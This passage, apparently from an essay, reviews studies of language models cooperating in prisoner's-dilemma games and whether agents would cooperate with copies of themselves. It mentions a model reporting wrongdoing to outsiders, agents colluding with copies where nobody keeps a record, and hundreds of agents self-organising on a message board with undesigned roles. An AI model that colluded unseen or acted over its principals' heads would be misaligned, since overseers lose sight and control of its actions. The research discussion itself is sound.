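Kundu and colleagues had another model classify the arguments in the players' written reasoning. Nearly all the players mentioned maximising their own payoff. Arguments like Hofstadter's became more frequent as the score rose, appearing in up to 96 percent of answers. Concern for the total payoff was mostly absent. The models therefore seem to have cooperated because they expected to earn more, not out of kindness.

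Written reasons can be misleading, however. *Why Did My Model Do That?* examines a model that sometimes reported wrongdoing to outsiders. Removing the ethical content from the scenario changed its behaviour more than any other change did, although ethics wasn't the motive it cited most. Changing one part of a scenario and seeing how the model's choice changes, as Kundu and colleagues did with the score, gives better evidence. Kimi's answers about decision theory are therefore much weaker evidence of what it would do if it met a copy while buying brakes than of what it will argue.

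Models' choices in games depend on details that shouldn't matter. *More at Stake* (2026) found that cooperation in repeated prisoner's dilemmas varied with the language of the prompt and the size of the payoffs. With no payoff above 1, all five models tested cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative. Two copies of a model may therefore behave less alike than their shared weights suggest if their principals write in different languages.

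A model's family is also an unreliable guide to how often it will cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models across 38 games and found cooperation rates from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Over four generations, the rate for OpenAI's models fell from 50.3 to 1.5 percent, while the rate for Google's rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent. An agent that expects a newer version of its own model to cooperate as often as it does could be badly wrong.

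No principal lost money in any of these games, and most of the prompts laid out the payoffs in full. Agents at work have to notice for themselves that they are in a dilemma, that a partner may be a copy, and that nobody is keeping a record. They can organise themselves outside games. Del Giudice and colleagues cite an incident in which about 700 of 1,200 independently launched agents did so on a shared message board, with roles and tasks that nobody had designed, but the incident doesn't show whether similarity, a common goal or plain imitation brought them together. A marketplace could test whether similarity matters by truthfully telling a random half of its agents that their counterpart runs the same weights, then comparing how many of the freight prices sent by each half were real.
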